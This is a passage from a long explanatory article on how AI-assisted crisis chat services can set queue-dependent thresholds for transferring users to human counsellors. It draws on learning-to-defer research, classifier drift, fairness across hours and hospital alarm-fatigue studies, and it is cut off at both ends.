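*g* = Σ *aᵢ* × max(0, *vᵢ* − *P*(*n*)) − 18 × *w*(*n*) + *f*(*n*) × *P*(*n* − 1).

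Here *aᵢ* is the number of people arriving per hour in band *i*, *vᵢ* is the net benefit of transferring one of them, *w*(*n*) is the number waiting, and *f*(*n*) is the number of conversations that finish per hour. The first term is the benefit from new transfers minus the price of their places. The second is the cost of waiting, and the third is the value of the places that become free. The service's average net benefit per hour, *g*, is the same in every equation, so the equations can be solved together for all the prices. When the queue is full, there are no new transfers, so the first term is zero.

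| State of the service | Evening threshold | Bands that qualify in the evening | Threshold at other hours | Bands that qualify at other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight counsellors free | 5.6% | A and B | 3.0% | A to C |
| All counsellors busy, queue empty | 15.6% | A | 9.5% | A and B |
| Queue half-full (four waiting) | 29% | A | 20% | A |
| Queue full (eight waiting) | no transfers | none | no transfers | none |

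The evening threshold is higher even when every counsellor is free, because a place filled now will probably be needed within the next half hour. In the evening, anyone in band A gets a place, people in band B get one only if a counsellor is free, and people in band C never get one. At other hours, people in band C qualify while at least three counsellors are free, and people in band B qualify until two people are waiting.

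With these rules, the counsellors would take about 297 transfers a day instead of 200 and reach about 66 emergencies instead of 58. The average evening wait would fall from seven minutes to about 45 seconds. Waits would be short despite the extra transfers because most of the extra people are transferred only when a counsellor is free. The total benefit, minus the harm from waiting, would rise by about a fifth.

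A service can start without solving these equations. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) suggest raising the required risk score by a set amount for every few cases in the backlog. In the invented service, raising it by about three percentage points for each person waiting would come close to the figures in the table.

### What happens when a system ignores the queue

Saketos and colleagues tested their rule on 50,000 questions from medical exams. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question 20 times, and the system used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. This measure was a poor guide to accuracy, since even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. The system therefore had to learn from the experts' reviews how reliable each level of confidence was.

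The clearest test compares two algorithms that differ only in the cost they assign to deferring. One uses the full marginal cost, while the other counts the expert's time but not the effect on the queue. The table shows how much each algorithm's cost exceeds that of the best possible policy, averaged over 24 runs.

| Chance that the experts finish a case in a round | Extra cost when the algorithm counts the queue | Extra cost when it ignores the queue |
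|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 | 42 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |

When the experts finish every case at once, no queue forms and the two algorithms are identical. At the slowest speed, ignoring the queue adds a loss equal to 8,605 wrong answers. A more cautious pair of algorithms gave a similar result, with extra losses of 66 and 10,060 at the slowest speed. The algorithms that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds, during which they could not defer the next question, however doubtful the answer. In a crisis service, someone in band A might arrive while the queue is full.

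Ignoring the queue matters much less when escalations are rare. On school mathematics problems, which the same model got right about 95% of the time, the queue was almost always empty and the extra costs were 35 and 71. A service whose responders are idle most of the day would gain little from a more complicated rule.

Adjusting the threshold to the queue cannot make up for missing staff either. In another experiment, on artificial data, Saketos and colleagues slowed the experts from one case per round to one every five rounds on average. The chance of error needed for a deferral rose from 12.5% to an average of 73%, and the share of cases that the model and the experts together answered correctly fell from 99% to 77%.

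A timetable of thresholds, with a strict one for the evening and a looser one for the rest of the day, would be easier to run than a threshold that follows the queue. In the invented service, the best timetable would achieve about half the gain of following the queue. It corrects for predictable differences between hours, but not for the chance arrival of three people at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) tested a similar idea in a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. One policy was given the exact arrival rates and staffing levels and adjusted to them, but ignored the number of posts waiting. It did much worse than the paper's own method, which follows the queue.

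### Deciding who waits and who reviews

The method proposed by Lykouris and Weng uses the length of the queue to set the escalation threshold. For each post, the system estimates the harm to expect if software alone handles it for as long as people are likely to see it. It sends the post to a reviewer if a weighted version of that harm exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review. This version of the method needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, which would help a chat service that faces unpredictable surges.

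But crisis support needs people for different cases than moderation does. Software can remove an obviously harmful post by itself, so reviewers are most useful for posts it can't classify with confidence. Someone in danger still needs a counsellor, even when a chatbot has identified the danger with high confidence. A crisis service can use the queue-length rule, but it should rank people by the expected benefit of a transfer rather than by the software's uncertainty.

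*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns cases in batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many each reviewer gets. The system does not model a queue. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge each case correctly, then searches for the set of assignments with the lowest expected cost of mistakes. A manager can change the limits for each batch without retraining the system, for example when someone is off sick.

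They tested it on applications to open bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and beat the main alternative in five of six scenarios, with no clear winner in the sixth. The analysts and the software each had to take a roughly equal share of the cases, so the results show the value of matching cases to reviewers but provide little evidence about how many cases to escalate.

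Batches suit decisions that can wait until the end of the day, such as whom to call back tomorrow. They don't suit live transfers because people would have to wait while the system collected the whole day's cases. A chat service could use both methods, with a threshold for transfers based on queue length and a daily limit for callbacks.

### When the software becomes less reliable

So far we have assumed that the risk scores stay accurate. In practice they can become less accurate, for example when users adopt new slang or an update changes the chatbot's replies. Wang and Rachev add this to the queueing model by letting the software switch at random between more and less reliable states. They prove that in every state, the best threshold rises as the backlog grows.

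The effect of drift is harder to predict because it creates reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The software makes more mistakes at any given score, which favors lowering the threshold to send more cases to people. But because more cases now need a person, each place in the queue becomes more valuable, which favors raising it. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold falls if the harm from errors increases at least as much as the value of a place. They consider this typical when a missed case does far more harm than a delay. The threshold is less certain to fall when counsellors are already busy.

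Suppose that one evening the invented service's scores begin to understate the danger, so that the true risk is 30% in band B and 8% in band C. If a place with a counsellor were still worth the same, the service should halve its thresholds. But a place is now worth nearly twice as much, because the people competing for places are in more danger. When all counsellors are busy and nobody is waiting, the threshold on the displayed score therefore falls only from 15.6% to about 13.7%. Band B now qualifies in that situation, but band C still never does, although about 25 people in band C are in an emergency over the ten hours. Even though the service knows that its software has become less safe, moving the threshold does very little to help.

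Overload and drift can easily coincide. A disaster or a widely reported suicide may bring more people to the service and also change what they write about, so that the classifier has to handle unfamiliar messages when the service is busiest. Wang and Rachev suggest keeping the queue short in normal times to leave room for extra cases during drift. This helps with short episodes, but during a long one the spare room soon fills, and the company would do better to restore an earlier version of the classifier or bring in more people.

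No threshold works beyond a certain load. Suppose an organisation sets a maximum score that it will leave to software, so that every case above it must go to a person, however long the queue is. Wang and Rachev prove that if these compulsory cases arrive faster, on average, than the team can finish them, the organisation must either break its safety standard or let the queue grow without limit. Only more staff or fewer incoming cases can solve the problem.

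Passing this test is necessary but may not be enough. If the invented service promised a counsellor to everyone in bands A and B, it would have 280 compulsory cases a day and enough counsellors to finish 384. But in the evening, 17.5 of these cases would arrive each hour and the counsellors could finish only 16. The queue would clear overnight, which would be too late for some of the people waiting. A crisis service should therefore apply the test to its busiest hours as well as to the whole day.

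Wang and Rachev's simulation has five reviewers and ten incoming tasks a minute. The total cost was 58.4 with a single fixed threshold, 27.0 with a policy that responded only to the queue, and 26.1 with one that responded to both queue and drift. Adding drift hardly changed the total, but it cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

The comparison with the fixed threshold is less convincing. Under that policy, only 0.22 tasks were waiting or under review on average, so the reviewers were idle about 96% of the time. If the costs are per minute, as they appear to be, the paper's inputs imply that a fixed threshold sending the riskiest 40% of tasks to reviewers would have cost about 24. That is less than the reported cost of the best policy, so the simulation does not show that a well-chosen fixed threshold performs badly.

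### The same risk at a different hour

Changing the threshold with the queue means treating people with the same risk differently. Someone in band C who writes at ten in the morning may reach a counsellor, while someone with the same score who writes at nine in the evening will not. Many people would call this arbitrary, because neither person chose how many others would need help at the time. A hospital that changed its definition of an emergency every few minutes would have trouble defending itself at an inquest.

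A fixed threshold does not make the hours equal either, since people wait much longer in the evening than in the morning, and it helps fewer people. Under a fixed threshold, a person in band B has a 60% chance of reaching a counsellor at any hour. Under the changing threshold, that chance is 64% in the evening and 98% at other times. For band C, it stays at zero in the evening and rises from zero to about 33% at other times. Everyone in band A still qualifies and waits less in the evening. No band is worse off at any hour, but people who write in quiet hours gain more. Going back to a fixed threshold would remove that inequality, but it would leave counsellors idle in the morning without helping anyone in the evening.

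This answers the objection only if busy hours affect everyone equally, and they probably don't. Teenagers are at school during the day, and many adults can only write in private after work. A service that is always strictest in the evening may give these groups less help, even if it never uses age or occupation in a decision. It should check who writes at which hours and how often each group reaches a counsellor. If the same people keep getting less help, it should move shifts into the evening before it relies on the threshold.

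Someone who is refused a transfer can still be offered one later. People usually keep talking to the software, so when a counsellor becomes free, the service can check again and offer a transfer to whoever then has the highest score. It can also keep a list of people who would have qualified at a quieter hour and offer them a call the next day.

### Other ways to handle a busy evening

One alternative is to keep the threshold fixed, escalate both people and let the more urgent one go first. Argon and Ziya studied this kind of ordering in a 2009 paper, which Wang and Rachev describe as an analysis of emergency triage when nobody knows exactly how urgent each case is. This approach is appealing because the system never tells anyone that they do not qualify.

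Suppose the invented service escalated everyone in bands A and B and always took band A first. In the evening, people in band A would wait about five and a half minutes on average, compared with two minutes under the changing threshold, because a counsellor would hardly ever be free when they arrived. Band B's queue would grow all evening. By 2 a.m. at least 15 people would be waiting, and the last of them would wait for more than an hour. If nobody gave up, the counsellors would eventually reach about 45 more people from band B, about seven of them in an emergency. But if each minute of waiting does 0.3 units of harm, the extra waiting would do several times more harm than those transfers would prevent. Relying on ordering alone would be better only if the harm per minute were less than about a fifth of that.

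Someone who is chatting comfortably with the software and does not know about the queue may lose little by waiting an hour, but a caller listening to hold music may lose more. The two methods also work well together, as in Lykouris and Weng's system, which decides both who joins the queue and who goes next. Even with a changing threshold, the invented service should take the highest score first when several people are waiting.

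Another option is to exempt band A from any change, so that the service never turns away someone with a 50% chance of being in an emergency. This has almost no downside in the example, because band A already qualifies until the queue is full, and under the evening rule the queue is full for about a second a night. The service could let band A exceed the limit of eight and promise everyone that people in band A will be accepted at any hour. It would fail to keep that promise only if people in band A arrived at more than three times their usual evening rate, because the counsellors could not keep up with band A alone.

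Reserve staff reduce the inequality for everyone else. If interrupting a supervisor counts as a loss of 5 units, as before, a counsellor's place in the evening is worth more than that once only one counsellor is free. With enough supervisors, the threshold would never rise above 12%, so band B would qualify at every hour. Few services have that many supervisors, but even one or two could cover the worst half hour of an evening.

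Some services could also put more resources into the software when human staff are busy. In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) study a system that decides how many resources to give a chatbot for each task before an unsolved task joins a queue for a human. They prove that their method keeps the queues from growing in proportion to time. Giving the chatbot more resources makes sense for a billing question but helps less when someone needs a person to talk to, and it could do harm if the company counts a conversation as resolved because the user stopped replying.

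### How much a minute of waiting costs

All the queue-based methods depend on a cost of waiting that someone has to supply. Saketos and colleagues assume the system has this number, and so do Wang and Rachev. When the person waiting is in a suicidal crisis, the number is largely a guess. It may also change from minute to minute, since the first two minutes could be harmless and the person could leave in the tenth.

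The guess matters more as the queue grows. If the invented service assumed 0.6 units a minute instead of 0.3, it would still transfer band B in the evening only if a counsellor was free. But the threshold with four people waiting would rise from 29% to about 45%, and with six waiting even band A would no longer qualify. This is another reason to exempt band A, because the service would otherwise turn away its most urgent cases based on a number nobody has measured. The service can improve the guess by recording how long people wait before they leave and, where they consent to a follow-up, what happened to them afterwards.

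The evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulations and exam questions. Saketos and colleagues simulate experts who are always right, Alves and colleagues test with synthetic fraud analysts, and Montanari and colleagues use artificial data. The proofs strongly support raising the threshold as a queue grows, but a crisis service would still need a trial to find out how much this helps.

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers work with perfect accuracy at a constant speed, but acknowledge that real ones may tire as the backlog grows. In the invented service, the changing threshold would keep counsellors busy for 77% of their available time instead of 52%, and give them about 231 false alarms a day instead of 142. The calculation assumes that they would respond as well to the last of those calls as to the first.

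## Allowing for alarm fatigue

A counsellor who has taken six false alarms in a row may skim the seventh transcript, assume the classifier has made another mistake and end the conversation early, even if nobody else is waiting. If the seventh person is in danger, the service has missed an emergency that its software correctly identified.

Hospital staff say people have alarm fatigue when they respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many that needed no action. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues reviewed 32 publications in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) and found that researchers have no agreed definition. Most of the descriptions they collected mix overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness. Separating the causes helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

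### Why people stop responding

Overload depends on how many alarms arrive, true or false. Each one interrupts other work, and when several sound at once, a nurse has to leave some unanswered. Spreading the same alarms over more people reduces overload.

Distrust depends on the share of alarms that are false, and it can develop even in someone with plenty of time. In laboratory experiments described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then cancelled the shock. When he gave the warning again, they showed fewer physical signs of fear. Hiring more staff does not remove distrust, because the share of false alarms stays the same.

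The survey *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* suggests that both causes matter. Nurses who heard more alarms that called for no action reported more alarm fatigue. So did nurses whose trust had been reduced by false alarms, even after the analysis allowed for the number of alarms. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 22% of the differences in alarm fatigue between nurses, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the distrust or the fatigue came first.

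People also tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. James Bliss and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995 with volunteers who worked on a demanding computer task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and about nine in ten volunteers responded to roughly that share.

Matching works badly when true and false alarms look alike. If a quarter of alarms are true and a counsellor responds to a quarter of all alarms at random, she misses three-quarters of the emergencies. With *B* at 50 and *C* at 1, responding to such an alarm is worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 1 = 11.75 units on average, so she should respond to every one, as long as she has time.

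Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes two kinds of trust. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed emergencies mainly weaken reliance. A service that raises its threshold to restore its counsellors' compliance will miss more emergencies. Supervisors who hear about those misses may start checking conversations the system didn't flag, which also takes time, although it may find some of the people the system missed.

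### How often hospital alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is the largest count of hospital alarms. It covers every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bedside.

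Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using stored heart traces and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% to be false. Even true alarms often required no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Some of this noise came from the hospital's own choice of default settings, which turned several of the manufacturer's silent messages into audible alarms. One of these was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that some patients have all the time, so their monitors kept sounding for a condition the nurses already knew about. Movement could also set off an alarm, even when a patient was only brushing their teeth.

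The number of alarms also depends on how often the software calculates a score. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) simulated alarms from sensor readings of 46 surgical patients. At the hospital's usual trigger for calling a doctor, scoring each patient once an hour gave about two alarms per patient per day. Scoring every minute gave as many as 70, because each new score is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. A chat service that rescores a conversation after every message has the same problem, so its operators should choose the threshold and the scoring interval together.

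### How nurses respond

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to see what nurses do when alarms sound. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 11,745 alarms went off and only 50 were actionable, or about one alarm every three minutes and one actionable alarm every 11 hours. Summaries of the study put the typical response time between seven and just over ten minutes, depending on the measure.

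The hospital's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster, and that responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. The first result would be expected if distrust builds up over time, although new nurses may also be more cautious. An earlier video study by the same group, published in 2015, provides more direct evidence on fatigue. It found that nurses took longer to respond after more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

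However, nurses responded to the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide took this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. On this view, much of what looks like fatigue is good judgement, because an experienced nurse knows which child tends to wriggle and which one is getting worse, and prioritises the second. The objection is reasonable, but 50 alarms are too few to show how often that judgement fails. That judgement also depends on knowing the patient, whereas a counsellor usually meets the user for the first time when the transfer arrives.

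### Deaths and the limits of the evidence

Judgement sometimes fails. Drew and colleagues describe a death at a prestigious American hospital. Several alarms for a low heart rate sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarm-related incidents. Hospitals had told it of 98 between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients had died. These figures include incidents with causes other than alarm fatigue, such as alarms that staff had set wrongly or could not hear. The true number of incidents is probably far higher, because hospitals reported them voluntarily. The Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

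Beyond individual cases, the evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients is thin, and much of it is self-reported by nurses. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies without excluding weak ones. They cite a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, a 2026 survey of nurses in children's and newborn intensive care, found only a weak link between fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for leaving care undone. The rate at which responses fall as alarms increase is also unknown. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, experts generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but lack evidence on the size of the effect.

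### The Epic sepsis model

Predictive software can burden staff with alarms, as bedside monitors do. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

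That predictive value is almost the same as in the invented service's widest policy, though that policy catches 90% of emergencies. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already acted. Only 183 of the nearly 7,000 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in good time, so a doctor would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

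Epic disputed the findings. In 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan team did not measure how staff responded to the alerts, so the study does not show that the model caused fatigue. It still shows why a service should count an escalation as useful only if it gives the responder new information.

### Adding the response rate to the threshold

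An escalation helps only if the responder acts on it. Let *r* be the response rate, the probability that a responder who receives a real emergency recognises it and gives proper help. Then

emergencies acted on = emergencies escalated × *r*.

In this example, the invented service has enough counsellors for every transfer, so capacity does not affect the results. The response rates in the fourth column are illustrative assumptions that no study has measured. The last column shows a worse case in which counsellors match their response rate to the predictive value.

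| Bands escalated | Emergencies escalated | Positive predictive value | Assumed response rate | Emergencies acted on | Emergencies acted on under strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% | 95% | 38 | 20 |
| A and B | 70 | 25% | 85% | 59.5 | 17.5 |
| A to C | 90 | 11.5% | 50% | 45 | 10.4 |

At the assumed rates, adding band C brings 20 more emergencies to a counsellor each day, but about 14 fewer people get help. Under strict matching, every widening of the policy reduces the number of people helped. Real counsellors would do better than strict matching because they can read the conversation, so the actual number helped probably lies between the figures for full response and those in the last column.

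A manager who doubts the assumed rates can calculate how far the response rate could fall before adding a band meant helping fewer people. Adding band C raises the number of escalated emergencies from 70 to 90, so it helps more people as long as the response rate stays above 70/90, or 78%, of its earlier value. If the rate was 85%, it could fall to 66%. Adding band B to band A is much safer, because the rate could fall from 95% to 54%.

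The same reasoning gives a threshold. An extra transfer with risk *p* gains *r* × (*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*) on average, assuming that an ignored false alarm does the user no harm. But it also makes counsellors slightly less likely to respond to everyone else. Let *d* be the fall in the response rate caused by one more transfer, and *G* the net benefit of all the current transfers if counsellors responded to every one. The loss is *d* × *G*, so the extra transfer does more good than harm only when

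*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *d* × *G* / *r*.

The right-hand side works like a shadow price on attention instead of time. With bands A and B, *G* is 70 × 50 − 210 = 3,290 units. In the table, the response rate falls by 35 percentage points when band C adds 500 transfers, so *d* averages 0.0007. The right-hand side is then 0.0007 × 3,290 / 0.85, or about 2.7 units, and the threshold is (1 + 2.7) / 51, or 7.3%. Band B still qualifies but band C does not, even though the cost threshold is only 2%.

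The invented service does not need to change anything with its current staff, because its capacity threshold of 15% is already stricter than 7.3%. Fatigue would matter if the service hired the 87 extra counsellors it needs to cover band C, because nearly nine in ten transfers would be false alarms. The service should test how its counsellors respond to frequent false alarms before it pays for that expansion.

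Fatigue also affects the choice between a fixed threshold and one that follows the queue. The second reaches about 66 emergencies a day instead of 58, but its predictive value is 22% instead of 29%. If counsellors respond properly to 90% of emergencies under the fixed threshold, the threshold that follows the queue helps more people only if they still respond properly to at least 79%. This comparison leaves out the benefit of shorter waits in the evening.

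Hospital response rates are a poor guide to these numbers because a nurse may hear an alarm every few minutes, while a counsellor in the invented service takes about seven transfers in a shift and spends half an hour on each. Staff who read flagged conversations all day, as OpenAI's reviewers do, are more like the nurse and may tire of false alarms much sooner than the counsellors.

### Measuring the response rate

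Most researchers measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires. Michels and colleagues counted 16 uses of a questionnaire or scale and six of direct observation. A questionnaire can show that staff are worn out, but it does not give a value for *r*.

Observing how nurses respond gives a closer estimate of *r*. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing the alarm without finding the cause did not count. By this standard, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. But these rates combine true and false alarms, so *r* is higher than the overall rate if nurses can tell the two apart.

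To measure *r* itself, a service needs cases it knows are emergencies. It can mix test cases into ordinary work, as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes an experiment of this kind, which used simulated patients to test a wearable aid that helps nurses sort alarms. Each nurse received 30 alarms in a session, only three of them important, and the researchers timed the responses to those three. Nurses responded much faster with the aid.

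A chat service could measure its response rate by having trained actors play users in danger. It would need roughly 200 tests to estimate a rate of about 85% to within five percentage points. At 30 minutes each, the tests would take 100 hours, as much time as the invented service spends on transfers in a day. Over three months, the service could run about two a day, in quiet hours. Counsellors should know that tests take place, though this may make them more alert and raise the result slightly. Tests of reviewers who read alerts would take only a few minutes each.

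The service also needs to know how *r* changes with the number of false alarms. Comparing busy evenings with quiet mornings would mix the effects of alarm fatigue with those of time pressure and tiredness. A fairer method is to randomly assign shifts a stricter or looser threshold and use the same test cases under both. Distrust may take weeks to build up, so a short trial could still miss it.

### FALCON and the tired expert

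Some researchers have tried to build fatigue into the software that decides when to call a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FALCON, which sorts images one at a time and either answers alone or passes the image to a human expert. Earlier methods of this kind assume that the expert is equally accurate all day, but FALCON keeps count of how many cases the expert has already handled.

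The method assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. If *x* is the number of cases the expert has handled in the session, accuracy during the decline is

low + (peak − low) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*x* − *m*))),

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep it is. Take values from the middle of the ranges for the main test, a session of 200 images: a peak of 90%, a low of 45%, *m* = 75 and *k* = 0.075. The expert then gets about 89% of cases right after 30 images, 68% after 75 and 46% after 120. The software alone gets 65% right, so after about 78 images the tired expert is less accurate than the software.

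FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions. It earns a reward for each correct answer, whether from the software or the expert, and the designers set a range for how often it may call on the expert. If it exceeds that range, the training process raises the penalty on each referral. Over many sessions, it learns that referring an easy case now makes the expert less reliable for a hard one later.

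Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between software and expert. FALCON scored highest on all four, by 3.0 percentage points on the main test and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others. Its lead grew with the expert's fatigue. When every method could train on the expert's particular pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 points with ordinary fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

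The experts in all of these tests were simulated. One test used a decline measured in real radiologists, whose recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. But the simulated expert still made errors at random, whereas a tired person might overlook one kind of case more than others. The model also leaves out breaks and treats every case as equally tiring.

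A more serious limitation for escalation is that FALCON counts cases without separating real emergencies from false alarms, so it models the tiredness that comes from work but not the distrust that comes from being misled. In its model, a counsellor who took ten real emergencies would be in the same state as one who took ten false alarms. Its solution is also hard to apply to a crisis service. When an expert tires, FALCON leaves more images to the software, which may be more accurate by then. A chatbot is unlikely to be a better choice than a tired counsellor for someone in danger, so a crisis service should bring in a rested counsellor instead. It can still borrow the idea of keeping a count for each responder, and send the next doubtful case to whoever has had the fewest false alarms that day.

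### Fewer alarms from the same patients

A few patients usually cause most alarms. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, a tenth of patients caused more than half of all low-oxygen alarms at every setting examined. In *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025), 174 people measured their blood pressure at home for a Dutch hospital, and 25 of them triggered over half of the alerts that nurses had to handle.

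An obvious response is to set limits for each person, because the same reading can mean different things in different people. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study in a Kenyan newborn unit, recommends an upper oxygen limit for premature babies receiving extra oxygen, since too much can damage their eyes. It recommends no upper limit for babies breathing ordinary air, for whom a high reading is reassuring. In a chat service, the equivalent might be a novelist whose characters often talk about suicide.

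The person who sets off the most alarms may also be the person in most danger. A chat service should therefore raise an individual's threshold only when a responder has found a harmless explanation, and only for a limited time. It should still escalate any message the explanation does not cover, such as one in which a novelist whose fiction set off the alarms writes about himself.

Suppressing repeat alerts carries less risk, because a responder has already seen the case. The Dutch hospital grouped each patient's alerts from one day into a single task, which turned 3,646 alerts into 2,101 tasks. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors announce atrial fibrillation only when it starts and stops. If a user's score crosses the threshold again 20 minutes after a transfer, the chat service could add the new messages to the same case and notify the same counsellor. The Philadelphia nurses responded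 faster to a patient whose alarm they had answered before. A sharp rise in the score should still count as a new alarm, since the person may have got worse.

### Delays and looser limits

Many of the problems that trigger alarms resolve by themselves within seconds, so a short delay keeps those alarms from sounding. In the intensive care study of oxygen alarms, the usual rule sounded an alarm when oxygen stayed below 90% for 15 seconds. Changing this to below 88% for 25 seconds would have cut alarms by 62%. *Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* estimated a larger effect for 20 babies with lung disease. In eight hours at home, a typical family would hear about 23 alarms with a limit of 90% and no delay, but less than one with a limit of 80% and a 15-second delay.

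Van Steenkiste and colleagues estimated that raising the blood pressure limits by 10 points for the upper reading and 5 for the lower would halve the alerts and save nurses about 100 hours a year. These figures come from replaying stored readings, so they cannot show whether the higher limits would harm any patient. The estimate also assumes that alerts which led only to paperwork had no clinical value. That is reasonable for alerts about stable patients, but nurses may also have dismissed some alerts because of alarm fatigue.

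A chat service could delay an alarm until a person sends a second high-scoring message. Suppose this removes 70 of the 210 false alarms from bands A and B, but also misses three of the 70 emergencies because those people stop writing. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the share of emergencies that counsellors act on from 85% to above 89%, since they would then help more people despite receiving only 67 emergencies. Transfers would also fall to 207 a day, close to what the counsellors can take. The service could miss fewer emergencies by escalating band A at once and delaying only band B.

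### Feedback to staff

Reducing the number of alarms may not be enough to restore trust. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that changed the monitors' default settings and gave nurses some training. Alarms fell by about a quarter, from 64,500 to 49,319, but alarm fatigue did not improve. Only 24 nurses completed both surveys, so the project could have missed a small change. Still, the result makes sense if distrust is the main cause of the fatigue. If 99% of alarms are false and a hospital removes a quarter of them without losing any true ones, almost 99% of the rest are still false.

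Training that changes what nurses do with alarms has had more success. A controlled study published in 2026, *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, tested a tool that reminds nurses how to manage monitors. Nurses given the tool adjusted alarm limits and paused alarms before procedures more often than those without it. They also responded faster and had fewer repeated alarms than before they received it, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence.

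Counsellors could also benefit from learning how their cases turned out. A counsellor sees every false alarm, but when she passes a user to a mobile crisis team, she may never hear that the user was in serious danger. Her impression of the system will then be worse than its real record. A weekly summary of confirmed emergencies would correct this, provided the system's record deserves more trust. If only 4% of a band's transfers are real emergencies, telling counsellors so may make them respond less.

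For the invented service, I would start by grouping repeated alarms, even though delays and individual limits remove more false alarms. Grouping is the safest first step because it saves work without hiding a new person from the counsellors. Delays and individual limits can hide real emergencies, so the service should test them on old conversations before using them. The service could also have someone check alerts before they reach the main responders, as Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses do.

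Reviews from 2026 disagree about how much such programmes achieve. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) associates combined strategies with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reports little direct evidence that alarm strategies improve patient safety and no proof that combining several works better than using one. A trial in a chat service would therefore need to count how many people in danger got help, because turning alarms off is enough to reduce their number.

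## Sorting cases by urgency instead of a single yes or no

So far the invented service has either transferred each conversation to a counsellor or left it with the software. Hospitals and ambulance crews usually use triage instead, sorting patients into several levels of urgency and giving the higher levels a faster and more expensive response. A chat service that used triage could give some help to the 580 people a day who would benefit from a transfer but don't get one.

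### A threshold for every step up

Each step from one response to a stronger one has its own threshold. Suppose that the stronger response averts an extra Δ*B* units of harm in an emergency, does an extra Δ*C* in a false alarm, and takes up staff time worth Δ*P* more to other people. The step up is worthwhile when

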